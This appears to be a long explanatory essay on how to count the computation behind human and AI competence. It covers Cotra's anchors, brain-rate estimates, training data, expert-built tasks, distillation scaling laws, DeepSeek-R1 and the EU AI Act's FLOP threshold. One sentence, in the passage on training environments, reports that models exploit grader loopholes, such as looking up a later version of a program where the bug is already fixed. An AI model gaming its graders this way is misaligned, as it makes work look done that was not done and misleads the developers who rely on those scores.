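For some costs, we can settle the matter by finding each person's true share. If two people share a taxi and one asks for a detour, the cost of the detour is hers, because it would disappear if she were not in the car.

Knowledge is different, because the extra work that each user makes necessary does not sum to the total. Suppose a navigator and an astronomer both use a table of logarithms that somebody spent 2,800 hours calculating by hand. The table would have taken just as long if the astronomer had never existed, so the astronomer adds no hours, and the same is true of the navigator. Yet if neither had existed, nobody would have needed the table, so together they account for all 2,800 hours.

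To divide the 2,800 hours, the two therefore need a rule, and there are several sensible ones:

| Rule | Navigator's share | Astronomer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1,400 hours | 1,400 hours |
| In proportion to use, if the navigator looks up nine numbers for every one the astronomer does | 2,520 hours | 280 hours |
| Whoever needed the table first pays for it | 2,800 hours | 0 hours |

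Each rule counts all the work exactly once. Game theorists have more principled methods, such as the Shapley value, which averages the work each user would add over every order in which the users might arrive. Here, it gives each user 1,400 hours. But the argument for it rests on fairness, such as treating users alike when they add the same amount of work. People can reasonably prefer another rule, and no further facts about the table would show them to be wrong.

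The same difficulty arises on the producer's side. A chemist who discovers a drug also raises children, argues about politics and sleeps, so it is unclear how much of her brain's computation went into the drug. The hour in which she had the idea accounts for 4 × 10^18 FLOP, ten years of work at 1,800 hours a year for 6 × 10^22, and her first 32 years for 10^24. Each figure is defensible, because the idea came from the years of work, and that work required someone who had grown up and learned chemistry. An estimate of shared computation therefore depends on two conventions, one for how much work to count and another for how to divide it.

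These conventions also limit what we can infer about one person from a shared total of computation. Equal division assigns a nurse and a fisherman the same 14 inherited lifetimes, although they use different knowledge and the nurse needs very little of the thought that has gone into fishing nets.

### If the brain's rate is wrong

Every figure so far uses 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, and this number is very uncertain. Carlsmith summarizes his report on the question in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, where he says he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does. His preferred method, which counts the signals that arrive at synapses, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, because both the number of signals and the FLOP needed for each are uncertain.

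Other methods widen the range further. One scales up to the whole brain from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. This gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second using a simple account of what the retina does, or 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s using neural networks that predict its signals. A very detailed model of single neurons could give 10^21, though Carlsmith estimates a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than that.

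A different rate would move all the estimates of human brain activity together:

| Brain's rate | One lifetime | Teachers' lessons and parents' attention | All research | All human brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 | 5 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^28 | 10^33 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | 5 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^30 | 10^35 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^32 | 10^37 |

A different estimate of the brain's computation per second would not change these ratios, because the same rate multiplies the learner's seconds and everyone else's. Teaching adds about 5% to a lifetime, and all human brains amount to about 100 billion lifetimes, whatever the rate. Finding the correct rate would change the anchor, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, but would not help to decide whether the anchor is an undercount.

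Raising the rate for the human brain does change comparisons with anything outside it. The evolution anchor rests on a separate estimate for worms, so it stays at 10^41 when the human rate rises. At 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain, all human brains together would also reach 10^41. People would then account for as much computation as the whole animal kingdom, which suggests that anyone who uses such a high rate for people should raise the rate for worms too.

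Open Philanthropy also distinguishes a rate of computation that is enough to do the brain's tasks from the lowest rate that would be enough. Carlsmith estimates the former, so the 10^35 FLOP is roughly enough for a computer to do the tasks of every human brain in history. We can't infer from it the least computation that could have produced the same culture, which might be far smaller.

### Which costs exceed one lifetime

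The table lists the estimates beside the three figures from Cotra's forecast. Adding the rows together would count some computation twice, because teachers and researchers are among the people who have ever lived.

| What the figure includes | FLOP | Lifetimes of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All research, shared among people now alive | 2 × 10^20 | 0.0002 |
| One pupil's share of teachers' time in class, over nine years | 10^21 | 0.001 |
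| Two hours of a parent's attention a day for 18 years | 5 × 10^22 | 0.05 |
| **Lifetime anchor before adjustment** | **10^24** | **1** |
| All human brains, shared among everyone ever born | 10^24 | 1 |
| All human brains, shared among people now alive | 7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 | 7 to 15 |
| **Lifetime anchor after the thousandfold adjustment** | **10^27** | **1,000** |
| All research in history | 2 × 10^30 | 2 million |
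| All human brains in history | 5 × 10^34 to 1.2 × 10^35 | 50 to 120 billion |
| **Evolution anchor** | **10^41** | **10^17** |

Step 4 is true if "the cost of human competence" means the total computation. In that case, the anchor is too low by about six orders of magnitude if only research counts, and by about eleven if all human thought counts. If the phrase means the marginal computation, the anchor is too low by about 5%, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the brain's rate of computation.

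If we divide the computation of everyone who has died among the people alive today, the lifetime anchor is too low by about an order of magnitude. If we divide it equally among everyone who has ever lived, the anchor is about right. If we count only the computation used for research, each person's share is almost nothing, even when it is divided among the living alone.

Cotra made the thousandfold adjustment mainly to allow for the inefficiency of machines, so it doesn't necessarily cover the shared computation, even though it is larger than any of the shared amounts. Someone who thinks the shared computation belongs in the estimate would have to add it before making the adjustment, which would raise the estimate from 10^27 to about 10^28 FLOP.

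## What AI systems inherit from human culture

Developers already make models that can do long multiplication, explain organic chemistry and write working programs, using a tiny fraction of the computation done by everyone whose thinking went into human culture, which is between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP. This is evidence against step 5 of the undercount argument if that step means that anyone who builds an AI of human competence must supply all of that computation.

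Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). For each token, the model uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters. Training takes roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The first stage of Kimi K2's training therefore took about

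6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is three times the unadjusted lifetime anchor. Moonshot did not have to rediscover arithmetic or chemistry, because people had already written them down.

### From reading to practice

Developers call this first stage pretraining. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The glaze ran because the kiln was too", it might give "hot", the actual next word, a probability of 20%. The training program then adjusts the parameters so that "hot" would get a slightly higher probability next time, and it does the same for trillions of other tokens.

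Some tokens are hard to predict from phrasing alone. If a textbook works through 47 × 36, a model that has learned the procedure will predict the digits better than one that has not, so training favours parameters that carry out the procedure. The model can therefore learn the method by processing some pages about it.

After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it on material that people make for this purpose, such as demonstrations, ratings and tasks. For demonstrations, experts write good answers, and the model learns to predict them. For ratings, the model generates several answers, people choose the one they prefer, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Each task comes with a way to check the result, such as a faulty program with tests that pass once the fault is fixed. The model makes many attempts,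 a grader scores them, and training reinforces whatever the successful attempts had in common.

A count of training computation covers only what the developer's computers do:

| What people supply | What the count can include | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text for pretraining | Processing every token | The authors' thinking, and the earlier work they relied on |
| Demonstrations | Processing every demonstration | The experts' time |
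| Ratings | Generating the answers and training on people's choices | The raters' time |
| Tasks with graders | Generating and scoring attempts, then training on the scores | The work of inventing the task and testing the grader |

Some counts are narrower still. The figure for Kimi K2 covers pretraining alone.

The lifetime anchor leaves out other people's work in the same way. A human lifetime and a training run both build on knowledge that other people worked out.

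### What the authors' time would cost

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They deliberately kept the estimate low by assuming that people write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time for thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560 to write, whereas its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, not counting printing. Even with these assumptions, writing the text would typically cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

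At the same typing speed of 30 words a minute, an author spends two seconds on each word, or roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP at Cotra's rate for the brain. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so Kimi K2's training used about 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP per word, roughly one eight-thousandth as much. Typing all 15.5 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10^28 FLOP of brain computation. The true figure could be much higher, because authors think and do research before they type, or lower, because people did not type every token.

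Developers have taken most of this text from the public internet for almost nothing. Some publishers and social media companies now sell licences, and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, lists both public and licensed data among its sources. Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should pay the people who wrote the text. This would make AI more expensive, perhaps too expensive for all but the richest companies, but it would not change the computation in a training run or require anyone to repeat the thinking that went into the text.

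So step 5 fails for knowledge that people have written down in a form a model can learn from. A defender of the step can still argue that models learn less from a page than people do, or that much of human competence was never written down.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. This includes speech addressed to other people but excludes reading. A child who reads for an hour a day at 200 words a minute would add about 26 million words over six years. About 100 million words is therefore a reasonable round estimate for a child entering adolescence.

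Recent models are trained on far more tokens. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion for a Korean model, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for another. DeepSeek trained the larger version of its V4 model on 33 trillion, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. DeepSeek's figure is more than a hundred times GPT-3's.

| Learner | Tokens | Approximate words | Multiple of a child's 100 million |
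|---|---|---|---|
| Child entering adolescence | | 100 million | 1 |
| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | 6 trillion | 60,000 |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | 9 trillion | 90,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 12 trillion | 120,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 25 trillion | 250,000 |

The word counts are rough, because the models' training data include computer code and many languages, and developers divide text into tokens differently. The Motif 3 data would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other schemes its developers compared. The A.X K2 data also include text that other models generated, so some of what A.X K2 inherits from human culture comes indirectly, through those models.

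These figures could mean that the undercount argument fails for AI, since a builder who can give a model 100,000 times as much text as any child gets has no shortage of culture to pass on. They could also mean that models inherit culture inefficiently. If a child can learn a language from 100 million words and a model needs trillions, something in the child's situation must help the child learn more from each word, and the builder has to make up for its absence with extra computation.

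The second reading exaggerates the gap, because the extra text also gives models breadth. They learn case law, organic chemistry, several programming languages and dozens of human languages, which no child does. Models can also learn a fair amount of grammar from little text. Warstadt and colleagues report that in the competition's tests, the best entries, trained on no more than 100 million words, beat models trained on trillions.

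But those entries had advantages that children lack. Most of the models reviewed by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* went through their training text between three and ten times. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times has processed a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers argue that people also revisit what they have heard, in memory, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating the two as equivalent. The training text was also not much like what children hear. Speech addressed to children made up only about a tenth of it for the winner of the second challenge. Models trained on more realistic text generally do worse than people on tests of grammar.

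### Lessons for one particular learner

A parent who says "cup" may be holding one, and may have noticed that the child was already looking at it. Bazin and colleagues mention gestures, shared attention and visible objects as reasons a word from a caregiver may count for more than a word from the television. The parent also hears the child's reply, so if the child calls a bowl a cup, the parent can correct that specific mistake within seconds.

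Pretraining data contains almost no examples chosen to suit the model. Many of the pages come from people trying to teach, and a good textbook puts its examples in a careful order. But these writers chose their examples for human readers, who already know what a cup is and tend to make human mistakes. For the model, the corpus is more like a random set of the potter's kiln firings than the two the master chose.

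Several BabyLM entrants tried to imitate a teacher by presenting easier text first, ranking sentences by length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity. Both Warstadt and colleagues and Bazin and colleagues reported that these orderings brought no consistent improvement. Later entrants had more success when they ordered text by its measured effect on the predictions of the model they were training. This fits the finding from machine teaching that a teacher usually needs to know how the learner draws conclusions. Short sentences are easier for people, but they may not be the most useful text for a partly trained network.

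Developers match the material to the model's ability much more closely when they train it on tasks, as a piano teacher does when choosing pieces for a student. Chris Barber, writing with JS Denain of Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or buy such tasks. Barber and Denain explain that a common training method compares different attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several buyers therefore want a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One researcher suggested moving on to harder tasks once the model solves a task about 70% of the time.

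The resemblance is limited, because the piano teacher can hear which finger was late, whereas a grader may return a single number for an hour of work. The training method then has to compare many attempts to find out what went wrong, and each attempt takes computation. A teacher's correction would save a human learner some of this trial and error, but the developer often has to pay for it, and that computation does appear in the FLOP count.

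### Do models only pass on what people know?

Some researchers think inheritance explains nearly everything about large models. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. On this view, a language model condenses and reorganises what people have written, much as a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers.

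Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the article, makes the idea more precise in a blog post. Culture passes from mind to mind through outward forms such as speech, diagrams or demonstrations, and a cultural technology changes how it passes, as printing did. Shalizi classes language models as a new form of information retrieval. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay that builds on the article, calls it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

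The best evidence for this view is how much AI systems need from people. Farrell and colleagues note that the learning algorithms are relatively simple, while the systems depend on libraries, the web, tens of thousands of paid raters, and users who know what to ask. They also expect models to be most accurate where training text is plentiful and least accurate where it is thin, as a summary would be. A person, by contrast, can act on the world, notice that a belief was wrong and form a new one. Farrell and colleagues accept that a machine might one day do this, but deny that adding data and computing power to large models would be enough.

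The opposing view is that AI systems now produce knowledge of their own. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaZero was not a language model. Mathematics provides stronger evidence. Systems built on language models have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades. Nobody had written those proofs before, so the systems could not have retrieved them.

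Training on tasks helps explain how a model can go beyond the text it learned from. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, as with the factors of 8,633. A developer with a reliable checker can let a model make thousands of attempts and train it on those that pass, even if nobody has ever written down a solution. According to Barber and Denain, this kind of training began with mathematics and programming, where checking is easiest, and has since spread to office work.

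The mathematical results are strong evidence against the claim that models are only a new way of looking things up. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that models depend on culture, because mathematicians posed the problems, invented the notation and proved most of the earlier results on which the new proofs rest. Human mathematicians depend on other people's work in the same way, and they still do more than look things up.

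For step 5, the important difference is where the computation takes place. People worked out the rule for integrating x² long ago, and no FLOP count for a model that inherits the rule includes that work. But when a model finds a new proof, the search runs on the developer's computers, so the developer has to supply the computation.

### What text leaves out

A model can inherit from text only what somebody wrote down. A book could give the correct angle for striking flint, as the tutors who spoke did in Morgan and colleagues' experiment, but the learner also has to feel how hard to hit. Skilled workers often can't put such knowledge into words. When they can, they may have no reason to write it down, because everybody in the workshop already knows it.

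People also record their successes more often than their failures. The master potter's lesson included a firing that went wrong. If a pottery manual gives only a safe setting, say 0.3, the reader can't learn from it how much higher she could go. Laboratory notebooks contain many failed experiments that published papers mostly leave out, so a model trained on the papers may have to repeat those experiments to find out that they fail.

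Finished text also leaves out the corrections that produced it. A published program, for example, doesn't include the earlier versions that crashed. A model that writes a program will make its own mistakes and end up with a half-working program and an obscure error message. Because its training text seldom includes this situation, the model needs practice to learn what to do next.

*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) argues that professional work depends on two kinds of knowledge that no model inherently has: how people get a task done, and how a particular company wants it done. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train AI models. Mercor makes its money by supplying this missing knowledge, so it has a strong incentive to stress the need for it, but its customers are spending a great deal to get it.

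### Buying the missing lessons

AI companies buy two main replacements for what text leaves out. One is the judgement of experts, who write tasks, demonstrate solutions and grade answers. The other is the reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated workplace where a model can practise. Barber and Denain's examples include an imitation of Excel where the model must build a table of revenue by region, and a copy of Airbnb where it must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

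The experts can be expensive. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. According to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor is one of several such suppliers, and developers also make some of this material themselves.

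According to Barber and Denain, environments cost about $20,000 for a simple replica of a website and around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. Each task costs another $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000. Much of the work goes into the grader, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including tricks such as looking up a later version of the program where the bug is already fixed. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

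They judge that computing will remain a much larger expense, and mention a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. For a single task, though, the costs of computing and of writing the task are closer. By one estimate, the computing used to train on a task costs about $2,400. Writing the task adds more than 80% to that cost if it takes $2,000, and about 8% if it takes $200. A FLOP count leaves out this added cost because it measures only the computing.

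One can put the experts' time into FLOP as well, with an assumption about pay. If Mercor's contractors earn $100 an hour on average, $4 million buys 40,000 hours a day, or 14.6 million hours a year:

14.6 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

This equals about 50 human lifetimes of brain activity, or about five times the computation used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP, based on DeepSeek's statement that the model uses 49 billion parameters per token. Teachers and parents added only about 5% to the computation of a person's first 32 years, so human teaching may be larger relative to the learner's own computation for AI models than for children.

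The comparison needs care, because the contractors' lessons can be reused for many models at several companies. Suppliers can sell the same task to more than one developer, and they charge four or five times as much for exclusive use. A school has to teach every new pupil from the beginning, but a developer can train one model on a task and then run millions of copies of that model, so the experts' time per copy is negligible.

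Step 5 is therefore partly right about knowledge that was never written down, because builders do pay for some of it again. But they pay the marginal cost of getting it from people who already have it, such as a lawyer who spends an afternoon writing a task on contract law. They don't pay the cost of developing that knowledge in the first place.

### A culture among AI systems

All of this concerns knowledge that people already have. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) ask how AI systems could keep adding to it. A model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which revealed that light behaves like a wave, could not have predicted the result, so somebody had to do the experiment. They distinguish taking in data from creating it, and they expect the supply of new data to become the bottleneck.

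A single learner can create data by acting and observing the results, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues find that it tends to get stuck. In a small, unchanging world, it settles on whatever works and keeps repeating it, so it sees nothing new. Similarly, a model that trains on its own text tends to lose the rarer kinds of sentence with each round of training. Opponents can keep giving a learner new problems to solve, but they need to be near its level. A beginner program that learns from winning would learn nothing by playing only grandmasters, because it would never win. If it plays copies of itself, its opponents stay at about its level as it improves. Yet contests between two players also eventually stop producing anything new, as the best strategies narrow to a small set that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

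Human culture has kept producing novelty for much longer. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute this to a mixture of competition, lasting relationships, imitation, language and institutions. Imitation alone would not be enough, because a learner can copy only what somebody already does. They propose that AI systems may need a similar social life, in which many agents compete, cooperate and teach one another, so that each invention gives the others something new to learn from. They call the result compounding innovation, which is close to what anthropologists call cumulative culture.

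The proposal rests mainly on analogy with biology. According to the proposal, each mechanism had brought only partial success in machines, and nobody had yet combined them all. Since then, models trained on tasks with reliable graders have gone beyond existing knowledge in mathematics without anything like a society of agents. The case for social learning is probably stronger in fields such as law or management, where ideas can't be checked quickly and people rely on one another's criticism to judge them.

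If AI systems do need a culture of their own, developing it will take computation that humans haven't already done. Suppose a developer ran 1,000 agents, each using as much computation as a brain does in 32 years. One generation would take 10^27 FLOP, the same as the lifetime anchor after Cotra's thousandfold adjustment, and ten generations would take 10^28. These agents could start from all written human knowledge, so they would use the computation to extend existing culture rather than rebuild it.

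## Distillation, where a teacher's computation can be measured

In distillation, a trained model called the teacher produces outputs, and another model, the student, trains to reproduce them. The student is usually smaller and takes less compute to run. A developer can separately measure the compute used to train the teacher, to generate its outputs and to train the student, whereas nobody recorded how much thinking went into the textbooks that AI models learn from. Distillation therefore shows how an estimate of the compute behind the student changes when each of these three amounts is included or left out.

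### How one model teaches another

In ordinary pretraining, the only correct answer after "The glaze ran because the kiln was too" is the actual next word, "hot". A trained teacher might instead give "hot" 60%, "full" 10%, "old" 5% and "purple" almost nothing. In distillation, the student learns to match the whole list, so a single sentence shows it that "full" would have been reasonable and "purple" absurd. The student adjusts its parameters to reduce

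loss = −Σ p_teacher(a) × ln p_student(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. Ordinary training uses the same formula, with 1 in place of p_teacher for the actual next token and 0 for all the others. A model that gave "hot" a probability of 20% would have an ordinary loss of 1.6 on that word, and one that gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.5. As Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues note in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), researchers still disagree about why learning from a teacher's probabilities helps. It may be that the ratios between wrong answers carry information, or that the teacher's targets are less noisy than real text.

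A developer can also have the teacher write worked solutions and train the student on them as if they were ordinary text. This passes on much less detail per token, but it doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities.

### A scaling law for students

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Teachers and students read different portions of it. In one set of experiments, six teachers each taught students of many sizes within fixed computing budgets. In another, the students stayed the same while the researchers varied how each teacher's budget was split between a larger model and more text. They then fitted a formula for the student's average loss, L_S:

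L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L*))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. L* is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, including for students stronger than those used to fit it.

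The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, so a very large student with unlimited text matches its teacher. The teacher's size and training affect the student only through L_T, so two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students, even if one took far more computation to train.

Past a certain point, a better teacher produces a worse student. As L_T falls, the first term of the formula falls with it, but the rest grows because the teacher becomes harder for the student to imitate. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap and find that it depends on how well each model can learn, not just on its size.

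### Whose computation to include

To compare distillation with ordinary training, Busbridge and colleagues had to decide what to include in the budget. They write the full amount as

FLOP ≈ 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T

F(N) is the computation a model with N parameters needs to process one token, and training on a token takes about three times as much. The three terms are for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher on its own text of D_T tokens. The student's training always counts. Including or omitting the other two gives four possible budgets:

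| What the budget includes besides the student's training | When it applies | Which method gives the better student |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The teacher exists, and its outputs are already stored or serve many students | Distillation, up to a budget that grows with the student's size |
| Running the teacher | The teacher exists but has to process the student's text | Distillation, again up to a budget that grows with the student's size |
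| Training the teacher | The teacher does not exist yet, but the developer will store its outputs for reuse | Ordinary training |
| Training and running the teacher | The developer builds a teacher for one student | Ordinary training |

At very large budgets, the difference disappears in every row because the student's size limits its performance, and both methods eventually reach that limit. Distillation reaches it sooner, but only if the developer doesn't have to train the teacher. If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, using the same computation to train the student on more text would improve it more.

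The best kind of teacher depends on which compute the budget covers. If it covers only running the teacher, the best teacher is a fairly small model trained on an enormous amount of text, since a small model takes little compute to run. If it covers only training the teacher, the best teacher reaches the desired loss with the least training compute, which means a larger model trained on less text.

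### One student, ten students and a thousand

Suppose training one student takes 1 unit of computation. Its teacher is ten times as large and read ten times as much text, so training the teacher took 100 units. Leaving aside the cost of running the teacher, the figures are:

| Number of students | Total computation | Computation per student | Extra computation for one more student |
|---|---|---|---|
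| 1 | 101 | 101 | 1 |
| 10 | 110 | 11 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 | 1 |

Even if all 1,000 students had the same parameters and abilities, the computation attributed to each would be 1 unit if we count only the student's own, 1.1 units if we divide the teacher's training equally among the students, and 101 units if we count all of the teacher's training for every student.

Running the teacher on one student's text adds 3.3 units, because processing a token takes a third as much computation as training on it and this teacher is ten times as large as the student. The developer can run the teacher once and store the results if all the students use the same text, but if each student needs fresh outputs, the total per student is 4.3 units, including the student's own training but no share of the teacher's.

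Suppose, again with an invented number, that a student would need 6 units of ordinary training to become as good without a teacher. Distillation then takes less computation in total once there are 21 students if it uses stored outputs, or 61 if it uses fresh ones. For a single student, it takes 104.3 units instead of 6. But a developer who already has the teacher saves computation from the first student.

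Human teachers and parents add only about 5% to a pupil's own computation, while running the teacher model in this example takes more than three times as much computation as training the student. The teacher model is more like a private tutor who reads every page along with the pupil and has a brain ten times as large as the pupil's. Busbridge and colleagues find that, for students of up to about 3 billion parameters and budgets above roughly 10^25 FLOP, the best plan uses about as much computation to run the teacher as to train the student.

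### Learning by trial and error or from a teacher

The students in these experiments learned to predict web text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the developer DeepSeek, compares learning from a teacher with learning alone on reasoning problems.

DeepSeek first trained a large model, R1-Zero, by trial and error. For each question, the model made 16 attempts, and a program checked the final answers. Training then made an attempt more or less likely according to

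advantage = (its score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 attempts are right, and only correctness counts, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, though nobody had explicitly taught it to. DeepSeek then used the same method, together with demonstrations and other training, to produce R1, a model with more readable output.

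To test whether a smaller model could do the same, DeepSeek trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. One learned by its own trial and error, and the other learned from about 800,000 examples generated by R1.

| Test | Own trial and error | Taught by R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH (school and competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
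| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the taught version typically solved about 22 and the self-taught version about 14. The gap was much smaller on MATH, where the self-taught version already scored close to full marks.

As in the sorting experiment, learning from a successful predecessor worked better than practising alone. Counting only the FLOP used to train the taught version is an undercount, because it leaves out R1's millions of attempts, on which the taught version's success depended. Adding all of R1's training to this one student's total would make that total extremely large, but DeepSeek used R1 to teach a family of models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and also released R1 itself.

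A longer or better-designed period of trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, might have narrowed the gap, and the comparison does not rule out that the smaller model could have caught up alone. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is effective and economical, but that going beyond what existing models can do may still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses the AIME result as an example of how one research project led to its conclusion, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) repeats DeepSeek's finding in a review of reasoning models, but neither reran the comparison. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) did new experiments with far fewer lessons, using R1's answers to 920 AIME problems set between 1983 and 2023. R1 got 85.4% of them right, and the researchers left the wrong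 answers in, so about 134 lessons ended in a mistake. The paper attributes the advantage of distillation to more flexible reasoning. So few examples can hardly have taught the students much new mathematics. They probably showed the students how to make better use of what they had already learned from human text.

### Escaping poor solutions

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had suggested years earlier that human culture might help brains in this way. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) starts from a problem in training neural networks. A network that improves by small adjustments can get stuck in a local minimum, much as a hiker in thick fog who always walks downhill will stop in the first hollow she reaches, even if the valley floor is much lower. Bengio proposed that brains get stuck too, especially when learning abstract ideas that depend on many layers of simpler ones.

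Another person's examples can help by changing what the learner is trying to do. A child may add small numbers quickly and accurately on her fingers. Writing sums in columns would slow her down at first, so on her own she might go back to her fingers. A teacher who asks to see the columns changes what counts as doing well, so being slower at first no longer looks like a setback. Bengio also suggested that communication lets people recombine ideas from different brains, so the population searches for good solutions as well as passing them on.

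Bengio thought it would be ethically difficult to test directly whether people get stuck without such help. He pointed to the effects of education on intelligence, observations of children who grew up in the wild, and simulations in which one network gives another hints. DeepSeek's comparison resembles such a simulation, and its result fits Bengio's hypothesis. But it can't show whether the self-taught model was stuck or just learning slowly. Hints can also cause learners to get stuck on a poor solution, as some inherited theories did in the wheel experiment.

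A single teacher and student can't show whether improvements build up over generations. Cook and colleagues (2024) studied this with reinforcement learning agents in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. In one version, each generation learned from what it observed during its episodes, without changing its parameters, which they compare to accumulating knowledge. In the other, each generation learned by adjusting its parameters, which they compare to accumulating skill. Improvements built up in both versions when agents balanced learning from others with learning on their own.

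As with the line of potters, the computation behind the latest agent includes the work of every earlier generation, but here a researcher who runs the simulation can add it up.

### What regulators count

Lawmakers have had to choose a rule for this accounting, because several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which computation counts towards this threshold:

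| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the developer builds into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No |
| Research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it | No |

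The general principle is to count whatever computation contributed to a model's abilities. A teacher's training clearly contributes to its student's abilities, but the Commission exempts it. A developer who copies a model's parameters has to count the computation used to train them, but a developer who uses the same model to generate training data for a student counts only the computation used to generate the data. This matches the budget in which Busbridge and colleagues include running the teacher but not training it.

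The treatment of synthetic data can determine whether a student model crosses the threshold. Suppose the teacher from the earlier example took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the student took 5 × 10^23. Generating the student's training text with the teacher adds 1.7 × 10^24, for a total of 2.2 × 10^24, well under the threshold. If the developer generates ten texts for every one it keeps, generation takes 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and the student is over the threshold. If all of the text is publicly accessible, the count drops back to 5 × 10^23. If the teacher's training counted, the student would be over the threshold in every case.

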